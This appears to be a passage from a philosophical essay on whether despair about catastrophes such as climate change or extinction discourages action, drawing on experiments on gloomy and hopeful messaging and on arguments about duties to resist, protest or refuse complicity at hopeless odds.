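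Hope of Rioux's kind needs similar care. A person who replaces probabilities with their square roots treats a one-in-a-trillion chance as one in a million. This does little harm to someone pursuing a career as a novelist, but when 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, almost no bet will look too unlikely to take, including bets that could harm people who never agreed to them. An effort that really has a high expected value doesn't need this extra weight to justify it, although the people doing the work may need hope to keep going.

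After a setback, someone who is one of thousands working on a problem should ask whether another year of her work would still do more good there than elsewhere. Morton and Paul think a person should ask whether continued effort will be enough, but that is the wrong question for her because her effort will almost never be enough by itself.

People trying to prevent a catastrophe can rarely replace that goal, but they can usually change their plan. MIRI, for example, kept its goal when it turned from technical research to seeking an international agreement. Stories about people who ignored the evidence and succeeded tend to obscure the difference between keeping a goal and keeping a plan. As Morton and Paul point out, for each of these people many others persisted on similar evidence and failed, and we can admire those who succeeded without copying their reasoning.

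## Does despair about the future stop people from acting?

People may give up on preventing a catastrophe because they conclude that nothing they do will help, or because they feel too distressed about the future to act. Philosophers have examined whether that conclusion is justified, and psychologists have tested whether gloomy news makes people do less. In both fields, most of this work is about climate change.

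### McKinnon's case against despair

McKinnon (2014), in *Climate Change*, treats despair as the opposite of hope. In her account, people who hope for something want it because they think it is good, and believe it could happen given what they know. Someone who wants to live for ever but knows that all humans die has only a fantasy. People lose hope when they decide that their goal is impossible or extremely improbable, and McKinnon uses "despair" for both cases. They then usually stop trying, which is often sensible, because some goals are out of reach. She thinks despair is tragic only when the goal is worth having and the person is wrong about the chances of achieving it.

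McKinnon writes about people who care about climate change, know which of their habits contribute to it, and still do nothing. She leaves aside despair about treaties and governments. Some of these people believe that cutting their emissions would make no difference, and others that they are unable to make a difference. A person can hold either belief without the other. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting would lengthen his life but also sure that he can't quit.

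Her reply to people who feel unable to act uses a test from the philosopher David Estlund. A person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, so failing to make herself try doesn't prove that she can't. Blaming human nature doesn't help either. Estlund imagines Bill asking whether his selfishness excuses him from behaving better, and being told that it doesn't. Others are queuing behind him with the same question, and each would get the same answer even if the queue included everyone alive.

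For a goal as large as stopping climate change, no one person passes Estlund's test, because she would not tend to succeed however hard she tried. McKinnon says that anyone who hopes to stop it alone should despair of doing so. The goal has to be making a difference to the outcome, so she turns next to people who think they make none.

She first points out that if no act, such as turning up a thermostat, ever contributed to climate change, then human beings could not have caused it. But most well-informed people accept that their emissions add something to the atmosphere. They believe that the addition is too small to make anything worse.

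McKinnon answers them with an argument from another philosopher, Shelly Kagan. In it, a torture machine has a thousand switches. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on, but each switch supposedly adds too little current for him to notice. Kagan denies that such a machine is possible. If somebody asks the victim after every flip whether he is in pain, his answer must change from no to yes at some point, so at least one flip makes a difference he can feel. McKinnon infers that at least one person's emissions must have made climate change worse, and that anyone's might do so next. She claims only that this is possible, and thinks that possibility is enough for hope.

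She counts a person as despairing if they think success extremely unlikely, so someone can accept Kagan's argument and still despair. If only one flip in a thousand hurts, each torturer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caused pain. With billions of people producing emissions every day, the chance that any one act is decisive could be far smaller.

### When one contribution is rarely decisive

Expected value can repair the argument. Suppose the victim's pain rises from 0 to 100 over the thousand flips, and a torturer does not know how many switches the other torturers have flipped.

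| How the pain rises | Chance that a given flip is felt | Pain it adds if felt | Expected pain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 steps of 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 step of 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

If fewer flips make a difference, each one that does must cause more harm, because together they cause all of it. A torturer may be right that his flip probably did nothing, but its expected harm is still a thousandth of the total.

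There may be no single decisive flip, because near the borderline the victim might answer yes on one occasion and no on another with exactly the same current. Even then, the chance that he says yes rises from 0 to 100% over the thousand flips, by an average of 0.1 percentage points each, so flips still make pain more likely.

The calculation works only if people don't know where they stand in the sequence. In the campaign that needs 500 of its 1,000 potential members for a 40% chance of success, a volunteer matters only if exactly 499 others join.

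| Number of others who will join | Chance that it is exactly 499 | What one more volunteer adds to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 999, equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 percentage points |
| Anything from 450 to 549, equally likely | 1 in 100 | 0.4 points |
| Anything from 50 to 149, equally likely | None | Nothing |

In the first row, the volunteer adds exactly a thousandth of what the whole campaign would achieve, as Kagan's reasoning suggests. With better information, she may find that she adds ten times as much, or nothing. A volunteer who knows that an effort is far from its threshold can't assume that she adds an average share of the result, unless her joining brings in others.

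Climate change is probably more like the torture machine, because damage grows as emissions accumulate and nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, such as the point at which the Amazon forest dies. A vote on a treaty is more like the campaign. A lobbyist who knows the treaty will lose by 60 votes has good reason to think that winning over one more legislator won't get it passed this year.

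An average share can also be too small to matter. Unplugging an idle phone charger makes a difference, but a tiny one. McKinnon accepts that many people are right to despair of making much difference, but argues against those who conclude that they make none. Someone deciding what to work on needs to know how much difference the work would make compared with other work, not just whether it could make any.

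### The value of despair

Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, defend a kind of despair that McKinnon's argument does not address. They mean an intense and painful emotion in which a great loss appears certain, very likely or already past. One of their examples is a person thinking about the floods around Valencia that killed more than 200 people in October 2024, after the world had known about the danger for decades. Another is a woman on Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, who expects rising seas to drive her from her home. She could agree with McKinnon that everyone's emissions count and still despair of keeping her home.

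Menges and Altehenger argue that despair is a way of taking in how bad such a loss is, as grief is when a friend dies. Someone who knew the same facts but felt nothing would not fully understand them. Despair also shows other people what a person cares about, and can remind those busy with smaller problems that this one is serious.

Menges and Altehenger tentatively suggest that despair gives people a break to rethink their plans. Psychologists have found that sad people deliberate for longer, attend more to detail and rely less on stereotypes. Despair resembles sadness, so it may have similar effects, though they admit this is armchair reasoning. They don't advise anyone to feel despair, and they accept that it can stop people from doing important things or lead to depression.

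The philosopher Jakob Huber makes a similar case for short periods of despair, which he thinks protect people from wishful thinking, complacency and fixation on a single goal. For example, campaigners who despair of keeping global warming below 1.5°C may turn to protecting the people it already harms.

*In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* argues that even deep and general despair can be justified. Nguyen accepts that individual acts make a difference. But the harm from a flight between Edinburgh and Berlin may fall on a Pacific island, perhaps centuries later, and nobody can sensibly weigh a slice of cheese against deaths on the scale that scientists predict. The distance and size of the harm also make it easy for people to deceive themselves about what they are doing. Nguyen argues that despair accurately represents this loss of control, and that a person who knew all the facts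 but never felt despair would not fully understand the crisis.

Nguyen's argument seems too weak to show that despair is fitting. He describes despair as presenting a situation as closed to intervention, but the features he lists only make intervention difficult, confusing and easy to avoid. Frustration or grief would fit a situation that is still open in this way, while despair would make it look worse than it is.

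Nguyen is more persuasive about the harm of telling people to stay hopeful. A climate scientist may have to hide her despair so that politicians don't dismiss her as hysterical, and a teenager may have to suppress his to get through his exams. Nguyen calls this "affective injustice", a term from Amia Srinivasan's work on anger, because people who did little to cause the problem must choose between responding to it honestly and functioning well. In a 2021 survey he cites, about 44% of 10,000 children and young people in ten countries reported despair about climate change. This injustice is a good reason not to scold people for despairing, but it doesn't show that they should act on their despair, and Nguyen allows that practical considerations may be decisive in the end.

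Both defences also deny that despair has to lead to inaction. Nguyen suspects that some of the Jews who rose against the Nazis in the Warsaw Ghetto drew courage from knowing that they would die anyway. Most people considering work on a future catastrophe are not in that position. Menges and Altehenger give a closer comparison, citing the sociologist Deborah Gould's finding that widespread despair over the deaths of friends and lovers came before and accompanied the growth of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the 1980s.

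Menges and Altehenger also cite three studies in which Lucy Bird and colleagues surveyed supporters of racial equality and climate justice movements. In all three, those who felt more political despair were also more engaged in conventional action, such as voting, signing petitions and attending peaceful demonstrations. These results count against the idea that despair always makes people stop acting, but they don't show that it made anyone act, because caring a great deal about a cause could produce both the despair and the activism.

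### Experiments with gloomy and hopeful messages

The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf thinks that a mass climate movement needs hope, though not optimism. He bases this view partly on the history of the American civil rights movement, according to Lenzi's *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future* (2023). If Moellendorf is right, bleak messages might make people do less.

The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), included 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to a control group that read a passage of literature or to one of 11 short exercises designed to encourage action, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a fact about emissions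 on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other exercise did. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was weak or moderate. Measuring only one of these outcomes would have given a misleading picture of the message's effects.

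The drop in tree planting may have little to do with despair. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, some of the reductions remained. They suggest that vivid accounts of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they did not test this explanation. None of the 11 exercises increased planting before the adjustment, and the largest gains in belief and policy support were only 2.3% and 2.6%. In a related study, neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted how the exercises would affect planting.

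Good news can also discourage effort. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016), 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in reducing carbon emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it did less to increase their motivation to help. It also didn't make them feel more capable of helping. A reader who hears that emissions have stopped growing may reasonably conclude that others are already dealing with the problem.

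Hope that a problem is already shrinking is very different from hope that one's own effort could help. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies and found that people who were hopeful about taking action themselves tended to be more engaged with climate change (a correlation of 0.40), while people who were hopeful because they thought climate change was not a problem tended to be less engaged (−0.40). Across all kinds of hope, the correlation with engagement was only 0.18.

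These correlations don't show that hope causes action, since people who are already active may become hopeful as a result. When researchers tried to make people more hopeful, engagement rose by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. If engagement follows a bell curve, there is about a 52% chance that a random person who received a hopeful message would be more engaged than a random person who didn't. Two in-depth programmes appeared to raise engagement by 0.49 standard deviations, but neither study had a control group. Geiger and colleagues also found that, once they excluded one outlier, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most, so a hopeful message that increases engagement may do so for a reason other than hope.

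Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study in which some people doubted that most others were willing to act, while others thought humans could not affect climate change because nobody can fight Mother Nature. Those who doubted other people's willingness were more likely to support climate policies and take political action, while the fatalists were less likely to. This fits McKinnon's view that people give up when they think a goal is impossible, but it fits less well with her use of the same word for people who think the goal is only very unlikely.

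The evidence is weaker for her hope that a better argument would get people to act. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that messages stressing the impact of actions such as donating and volunteering reliably convinced people that these actions had more impact, but did not consistently get them to act. Asking people to imagine a future involving themselves or someone close to them was among the most effective approaches. In another large online experiment, Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Chilling results*, found that a simple call to take action worked at least as well as messages appealing to positive or negative emotions.

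Because these effects are so small and inconsistent, campaigners have little reason to make a forecast sound better or worse than they believe it is. They may do more good by giving an honest forecast and telling people which specific actions they can take.

### The drop in the bucket

People may also hold back because their help would leave so much undone. In one earlier experiment, people were less willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 lives when the refugee camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. In another, donors gave much less to a starving child after learning that she was one of millions who needed food.

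Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, tested whether this happens with very small numbers. They paid 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each for completing a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who saw one child in need gave an average of 26.5 kronor. Students who saw two children gave 20.2 kronor, about 24% less, even though they had read that their money would also go to just one child.

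The students who saw two children didn't know which one they would be helping, and this uncertainty could explain the result. Later experiments named the child, but they measured the "warm glow" people expected to feel from giving rather than actual gifts. In a sample of 543 Americans, the average rating was 54.9 out of 100 for helping one child, 50.8 when another child was beyond help, and 47.1 when six were. However, people who could help two children but not a third expected slightly more warm glow than people who simply helped two, though the difference could have been due to chance.

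Västfjäll and colleagues think that bad feelings about the children who can't be helped reduce the "warm glow" people get from helping. When they replaced the six other children with plain shapes, the warm glow did not fall. When they used unpleasant pictures unrelated to the children, such as a shark, it fell about as far as it had with the six children. If this is right, people can lose the motivation to help without believing that their help is useless. A philosophical argument that every contribution counts would then not address the cause of their lost motivation.

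The refugee camp example also shows how someone could misuse a tractability score. Saving 4,500 people solves about 41% of the problem in the smaller camp and 1.8% in the larger one, so the same water looks 23 times less effective in the larger camp if a donor considers only the share of the problem solved. The importance score would correct for this, but a donor who rejects a cause on tractability alone will not use it. Comparing causes may also discourage people by making them think about everyone they will not help, but these experiments did not test this because nobody had to rank causes.

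### Choosing a life's work

Nearly all of these studies measured small acts, such as sharing a post, or intentions that participants reported soon after reading a message. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years on pandemic prevention will have read many messages, talked to friends and colleagues, and considered salary and family. Reading a gloomy text for a few minutes also can't reproduce the despair of someone who has watched a cause fail for years.

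Most participants were students or members of the public, who usually care about climate change but do little about it. Only one of the 46 studies that Geiger and colleagues combined looked at climate activists. Committed people might respond differently, in either direction, because they care more about the outcome and may have more to lose by giving up hope.

Average effects can hide the few career choices that matter most for recruitment. The 63-country experiment had about 5,000 people in each group. If the gloomy message had persuaded one reader in 1,000 to make climate change their career, none of the four measures would have detected those five or so people. Yet five careers might do far more good than the lost trees would have. The message could equally have discouraged five people from such careers, and the results would have looked the same.

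The findings on climate change may not apply to extinction or AI. A person who worries about warming can eat less meat or support a carbon tax, while a person who fears an engineered pandemic or a superintelligent machine has fewer obvious things to do. If whether people act depends more on having a concrete task than on their mood, warnings about those threats could be more discouraging than warnings about the climate.

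A careers charity could test whether despair stops people from acting. It could randomly give people who ask for its advice one of two accurate accounts of the same risk, one that begins with the poor odds and one that begins with what another worker could contribute. Five years later, it could check what jobs they have. If 10% of people took a job reducing the risk after reading the first account and 12% did after reading the second, the charity would need to follow about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

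## Can there be a duty to try when failure is nearly certain?

An experiment could show whether people who expect to fail still act, but not whether they ought to. Some people think certain threats are so terrible that anyone who sees them coming must resist, whatever the odds.

### The success condition in the ethics of war

Theories of just war usually forbid a country to fight unless it has a reasonable chance of winning, and many philosophers apply the same rule to a person who injures an attacker in self-defence. Daniel Statman examined this "success condition" in a 2008 article, which Hereth (2022) quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors*. Statman explains that a war that achieves its goal has at least some meaning, while a war that fails has caused terrible suffering for little or nothing.

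Requiring a war to have a reasonable chance of success is stricter than applying an expected value test. Suppose a war would kill 10,000 people and has a 5% chance of stopping the murder of a million. It would save 50,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as it would take. Someone who requires a reasonable chance of success would still forbid it, because the 10,000 will probably die without stopping the murders.

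The Warsaw Ghetto uprising is the best-known counterexample. In April 1943, Jews in the ghetto took up arms against the Germans deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* cites the historian Yisrael Gutman's figure of about 750 fighters in two organisations. According to a history excerpted by Litrix, one organisation had two rifles, a few captured machine guns, a few hundred grenades, and several hundred pistols with at most 15 shots each. The fighters knew they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history".

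Under the success condition, the Warsaw Ghetto fighters had no right of self-defence to kill the people who had come to murder them. Statman calls this result shocking. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews objections to the uprising from several rabbis, but few people would say that the fighters wronged the Germans they shot.

Expected value can justify the uprising only if the fighters had some chance of escape. The Germans meant to kill everyone in the ghetto anyway, so the fighters had very little to lose, and even a slight chance was worth taking. A few did escape, but most of the fighters did not count on that chance. Most people would judge the fighters the same way even if there had been no chance at all.

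### Fighting for honour

Statman keeps the success condition and argues that the fighters met it, because success depends on an act's goal and theirs was to defend their honour. An aggressor who treats people as objects threatens their standing as well as their lives, and in Statman's view they can't answer that threat just by thinking well of themselves. They need to do something that shows the aggressor, themselves and any audience that they are not objects. Determined resistance does this even if it saves nobody, so it almost always achieves its goal.

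Self-defence must also meet a necessity condition, which rules out harming an attacker when something less harmful would work as well. The philosopher Joseph Bowen objects that Statman has to show why people can defend their honour only by hurting someone, or at least why nothing less harmful would work.

Hereth turns this into a dilemma for Statman's theory. Most people in the ghetto did not fight. If they kept their honour, violence was not necessary to keep it, so the fighters did not meet the necessity condition. If they lost it, the theory is insulting to the victims of a genocide. The same problem arises when a woman breaks the wrist of a rapist she cannot stop. She surely may do so, but it would be cruel to say that a woman who did not fight back had lost some of her honour.

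Rabbi Yehiel Yaakov Weinberg, who survived the ghetto, refused to make the ranking Hereth fears. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Does Halacha approve of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising?*, he saluted the fighters for restoring national honour, praised those who died keeping their faith, and rebuked people who criticised the Jews whom the Germans took away without a fight. His view is more humane than one that reserves honour for fighters. But if keeping the faith was enough to preserve honour, Statman still has to explain why anyone needed to fight.

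Even if he can, he has defended only a right to resist, and leaves open whether victims have an obligation to do so. Philosophers who believe in such an obligation place limits on it. Candice Delmas, who argues for a duty to resist injustice, concedes that it does not require dangerous acts or the sacrifice of one's life. Carol Hay thinks that an oppressed person can sometimes do nothing more than recognise that her situation is wrong, and that this is then enough. So even defenders of a duty to resist would not say that anybody had to fight in the most common example of resistance at hopeless odds.

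### Protest that changes nothing

Speaking out usually requires less sacrifice than fighting, so a duty to do it is easier to believe in. People protest against an injustice to end it, to stop it happening again, or at least to trouble some consciences. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979), Thomas Hill asked whether a person should still denounce a wrong when none of these results is likely, the wrongdoers will not listen, and protesting is inconvenient or risky.

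Edmund Tweedy Flanigan argues in *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that protest is a fitting response to a wrong, as gratitude is to a kindness. In 1942 the students of the White Rose campaign handed out anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich, and the Nazis killed them for it. They did not bring down the regime, but Flanigan thinks their protest was worthwhile because somebody ought to say no to such a wrong.

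On this account, a fitting protest is aimed at those responsible, is not excessive, and is strong enough to be an adequate response to the wrong. Holding up placards would not have been an adequate response to extermination, so the ghetto fighters were justified even though they could not prevent it. Flanigan doesn't need to claim that anyone's honour was at stake, and so avoids insulting those who did not fight. Gratitude can be fitting without being compulsory, and the same may be true of armed protest.

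This account does not carry over easily to catastrophic risk. Some threats, such as asteroids, involve nobody to protest to. A company that builds a dangerous technology can hear a protest, but its managers, unlike the men who ran Treblinka, may sincerely believe that they are making the world safer. The requirement that a protest match the wrong is also hard to apply when the wrong is a 5% chance of killing everyone. If protesters look only at the possible death toll, no act will seem excessive, even the kind of violence that PauseAI and Yudkowsky condemned after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Protesters therefore need a limit on what they may do to other people that doesn't depend on the size of the threat.

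### Symbolic utility

Robert Nozick tried to include such reasons in decision theory. In his lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, which became part of his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, he observed that people often value an act for what it stands for. He calls this value the act's symbolic utility. For example, people may spend more to rescue one trapped miner than they would to prevent accidents that will kill several, because the rescue expresses how much they value a life.

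He proposed that people choose the act with the highest "decision value":

*W*c × causal expected utility + *W*e × evidential expected utility + *W*s × symbolic utility

The first term counts what the act would cause, and the second counts what it is a sign of. For example, one person's decision to vote is a sign that similar people will vote too. The three *W*s are the weights the person gives to each kind of reason.

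Suppose a biologist's employer plans an experiment that will start an epidemic and kill 10,000 people. If she resigns publicly, there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the employer will cancel it, so resigning saves 2 lives in expectation. If she stays and improves the laboratory's safety, she will save 10 in expectation. Resigning would also symbolize opposition to the experiment, and she values that as much as saving 50 lives. In this example, the causal term has a weight of 1 and the evidential term is left out.

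| Weight on symbolic utility | Decision value of staying | Decision value of resigning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 52 |

She should resign if the weight is above 0.16. Even if resigning had no chance of stopping the experiment, she should still resign if the weight is above 0.2. Symbolic utility can therefore support an act however unlikely it is to succeed. Nozick denied that symbolic utility follows an expected value formula, so a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value.

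The biologist can get either answer by choosing the weight. Nozick had no theory of what the weights should be and said he would welcome one. He also assumed that an act can't have more symbolic utility than the thing it stands for, but this limit hardly matters when the act stands for the survival of humanity. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, if a vigil's symbolic utility were a billionth of their value, it would be worth as much as saving 10 million people. The vigil would have this value even if it had no chance of helping, whereas Pascal's mugger had to persuade his victim that there was some chance he would pay.

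Nozick warned against acts whose symbolic meaning is so attractive that people ignore terrible consequences. He thought a rational person would look for a less harmful act that was almost as satisfying. For example, a public letter might express the biologist's opposition nearly as well as resigning would.

In *Simbolismo político contraproducente*, which first appeared in English in 2001, Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón argue that decision theory doesn't need a separate term for symbolic utility. A person can want to perform an act for its own sake, as people play tennis because they enjoy it. Someone who wants to express a principle and does so has achieved an ordinary goal by ordinary means. Pincione and Tesón also insist on independent evidence of what people want, because otherwise an analyst can call any choice rational by adding enough symbolic utility to explain it. They think ignorance,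 error and insincerity explain most cases in which people support policies that frustrate their own stated aims.

A post by Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2011) objects on moral grounds that people who act symbolically care more about the values they express than about the people they say they want to help. A commenter on *The Semiotic Fallacy*, a forum post about judging acts by what they symbolise, answers that people often still value symbolic acts after thinking carefully about why they perform them. Both can be right. A widower who visits his wife's grave does nothing wrong by caring about what the visit means, but he would be wrong to leave a sick child without care in order to go.

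Symbolic utility has a deeper problem as a basis for duty, because it depends on what a person happens to value. Someone who finds no meaning in protest would have no symbolic reason to protest. Nozick remarked that Kant would not have wanted to rest morality on something so contingent. If the White Rose students had a duty to speak, that duty did not depend on whether they found protest meaningful.

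### What people cannot do and what they will not do

David Estlund, whose test of ability McKinnon used against climate despair, argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that people are wrong to reject ambitious demands merely because nobody will meet them. A demand fails if people are unable to meet it, but not if they will simply refuse. A lecturer is very unlikely to dance like a chicken in front of a class, but could easily do it. If morality required the dance, its improbability would not excuse the lecturer.

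Predicting that governments will never agree on limits to a dangerous technology does not refute the claim that they ought to. If they could agree, the prediction may even amount to accusing them of failing in a duty.

A demand can be sound and still be a poor guide to planning. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it and could write the review on time, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish. He ought to accept and write the review, but it does not follow that he ought to accept, given that he won't write it.

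Campaigners face the same difficulty. Suppose governments ought to ban a risky kind of research and inspect every laboratory. Doing both would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, but a ban without inspections would drive the research into hiding and raise the chance to 12%. If governments could carry out inspections but never will, they are to blame, and campaigners can keep saying so. But anyone who helps pass the ban alone has made the catastrophe more likely. Given Estlund's distinction, campaigners can still demand that governments do both, but they also have to forecast what governments will do.

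### Hopeful pessimism

Mara van der Lugt, in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), tries to separate action from forecasts more completely. She writes mainly about climate change, and rejects the choice Noam Chomsky offers between giving up as a pessimist and getting to work as an optimist, arguing that a person can expect the worst and keep going. She thinks such people may last longer as activists, because those who depend on good news burn out when it stops coming.

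New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* describes the hope that van der Lugt recommends as "value-oriented", because people express it by committing themselves to what is right, and it doesn't depend on a prediction. She thinks justice, dignity and solidarity justified the Warsaw uprising even without victory. (Yudkowsky's "dignity" measures changes in the odds of survival instead, so a gesture that leaves them unchanged earns none.) In another example, from *The Lord of the Rings*, Sam goes on towards Mount Doom after he realises that he and Frodo will probably not return.

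*Hope Without God?*, a hostile review of the book *Hopeful Pessimism* in First Things, argues that pessimistic activism is confused. If it is really too late, activism is pointless, and if it isn't, activists have some ordinary hope and are not true pessimists. The philosopher Andrew Chignell, in an essay also called *Hopeful Pessimism*, helpfully distinguishes the duty to act from the hope of success. On a Kantian view, someone who gives to charity because she ought to has acted rightly whether or not the money helps anyone. She also hopes that it will, which requires her to think it possible, as in McKinnon's account of hope, but her duty does not depend on good odds.

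Van der Lugt has a better answer to the deck-chair objection in the case of climate change, where efforts can partly succeed. Even after the world passes a point of no return, people can prevent some suffering, and she says they have a duty to do so. That is convincing, but it means their efforts are not hopeless, since they can achieve part of another goal after missing the first. An expected value calculation would also show this. Extinction allows less partial success. People who failed to prevent it might delay it or comfort one another beforehand, but nobody would be left to rescue afterwards.

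Van der Lugt's view still requires us to compare plans. According to The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025), she draws from Albert Camus the idea that we owe it to other people to prevent their suffering "as best we can". Doing that means asking which efforts prevent the most suffering. Van der Lugt believes we already know what we have to do about climate change. But people who agree about the danger of advanced AI disagree about whether a slowdown would reduce or increase it, so commitment to the right values does not settle what to work on.

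### Duties to try, to speak and not to contribute

Someone who feels bound to resist a catastrophe may think they must try to prevent it, must speak out against it, or must not help cause it. These duties depend to different degrees on the odds of preventing the catastrophe.

A duty to try is hardest to defend when it is said to hold "whatever the odds", because trying uses time and money that could go to something else. If a child is drowning and a swimmer can attempt a rescue safely, the swimmer should go, even with a 1% chance of reaching him. But if the swimmer could certainly save a second child nearby, hardly anyone would tell the swimmer to go to the first instead. The ghetto fighters had no better use for their pistols, but most people who want to reduce catastrophic risk do have other options.

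A wasteful gesture may therefore wrong the people it is meant to honour. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 million spent on AI safety saves an expected 80 people now alive. If a donor instead spends the money on a monument to future generations that affects nobody's decisions, the donor gives up those 80 expected lives and denies future people a slightly better chance of existing. A parent who spent a child's medicine money on a vigil for the child would be making the same mistake. The duty to try is then a duty to give some reasonable share of one's effort to the threat and to use it well, and it holds even when the odds of success are low, though not when the effort would have no effect at all.

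Speaking out usually requires much less sacrifice. *Protest as Democratic Communicative Resistance against Injustice* cites Delmas's argument that everyone has a general duty to support justice, which people violate when they respond to injustice with silence and inaction. People may have a duty to do more than speak when they share responsibility for the wrong. In LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023), a writer discusses the marchers who used the slogan "Not in Our Name" to oppose the Iraq war. The writer thinks they had a special responsibility to stop their own government, because they had put it in power and were best placed to change its course, and that they should have tried harder. By that reasoning, employees of a company that is taking a grave risk have a greater duty to act than strangers do.

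The duty to speak has exceptions too. An inspector who would lose access to a laboratory by criticising it in public may do more good by keeping quiet for a year. Hill calls this "calculated silence" in his title. But frightened people can always tell themselves they are being strategic. An inspector is harder to suspect of this if she decides in advance what finding would make her speak, and tells a colleague.

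The duty not to contribute depends least on the odds of success, because almost anyone can refuse to do something. Bernard Williams gave the classic hard case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams criticized utilitarians for finding it obvious that George should accept, as if it made no difference that he himself would be making the weapons.

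Staying silent can also be a way of taking part. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) gives the example of a company where many people know about negligent or criminal conduct and say nothing. An engineer who does no work on a dangerous project may still help it continue if her silence lets managers tell the public that nobody inside has any doubts.

Refusing has a downside when the person who refuses could have made things safer. The biologist can expect to save 10 lives by staying but only 2 by resigning. She may be able to avoid the choice by refusing to work on the experiment, saying publicly why, and continuing to improve the laboratory's safety. If her employer won't allow that and she resigns to avoid taking part, she can expect to save eight fewer lives, and that loss falls on other people rather than on her.
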